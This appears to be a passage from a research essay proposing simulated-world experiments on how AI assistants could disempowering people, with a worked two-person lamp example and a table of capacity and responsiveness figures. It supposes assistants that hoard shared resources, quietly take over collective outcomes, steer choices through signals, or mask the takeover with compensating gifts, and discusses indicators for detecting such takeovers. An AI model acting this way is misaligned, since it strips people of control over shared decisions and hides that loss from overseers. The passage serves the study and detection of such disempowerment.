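We could test some of these ideas in a simulated world whose rules we know completely. The grid worlds of Yang and colleagues are a good starting point, but they score people one at a time and include no collective decisions. We could add a situation like one of the paper's examples, in which a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, making it harder for other members of the team to coordinate their work.

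The new world would have several people, private outcomes that each person controls, and a shared outcome that depends on everyone. Researchers would have an assistant take over the shared outcome in different ways and compute individual, independent and joint capacity each time. They should also measure responsiveness, because the assistant might influence people's choices instead of replacing them.

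We can work out a small version in advance with the left-right lamp, which takes a random colour when Ana and Ben press different buttons. Each of them also has a lamp at home. For the individual figures, we treat the other person's press as a coin toss. For responsiveness, we assume that each person is equally likely to want red or green, and equally likely to want their home lamp on or off, independently of the other person. All figures are in bits.

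| What the assistant does | Each person alone | Independent capacity | Joint capacity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.19 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Sets the shared lamp itself | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sends a signal that both always follow | 1.19 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Sets the shared lamp and gives each person a second lamp at home | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All four measures fall if the assistant simply takes the lamp, but only responsiveness falls if it takes over the signal. If the assistant compensates Ana and Ben with extra lamps, every measure rises, so the researchers would also need to score the shared lamp separately.

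The experiment would be more informative if the assistant learned its own behaviour and nobody knew the result beforehand. It would have to stay small, because the number of possible action sequences grows quickly with the number of people. With five possible actions at each of three steps, one person has 125 sequences, two people have 15,625 joint sequences, three have about 2 million, and five have about 30 billion. The simulated people should also be able to learn. Yang and colleagues keep the user's and the bystander's behaviour fixed, and acknowledge that real people may adapt to being disempowered repeatedly. If simulated neighbours stopped voting once their votes no longer counted, they would look apathetic in the record.

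To test whether these quantities could be estimated in a real society, the researchers could give a second team only the record of what people did and what happened, without the rules. The second team would try to identify when the assistant took over, using override rates, AI's share of decisions or any other indicator. Because the researchers would know the true capacities, they could count the takeovers each indicator missed and the false alarms it produced.

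The same simulated world could also help test whether a collective loss matters. After the takeover, the researchers could change the assistant's goal, or introduce a flood that made everyone want a different shared outcome. They could then compare how often individuals attained their goals in this world and in worlds where people had kept control. Barnett would expect legal protections to keep individuals safe, while his critics would expect private losses to follow the shared one. Because the researchers would set how well the simulated laws held up against the assistant, the results would show how strong those laws had to be to protect people, but not whether real laws would be that strong.
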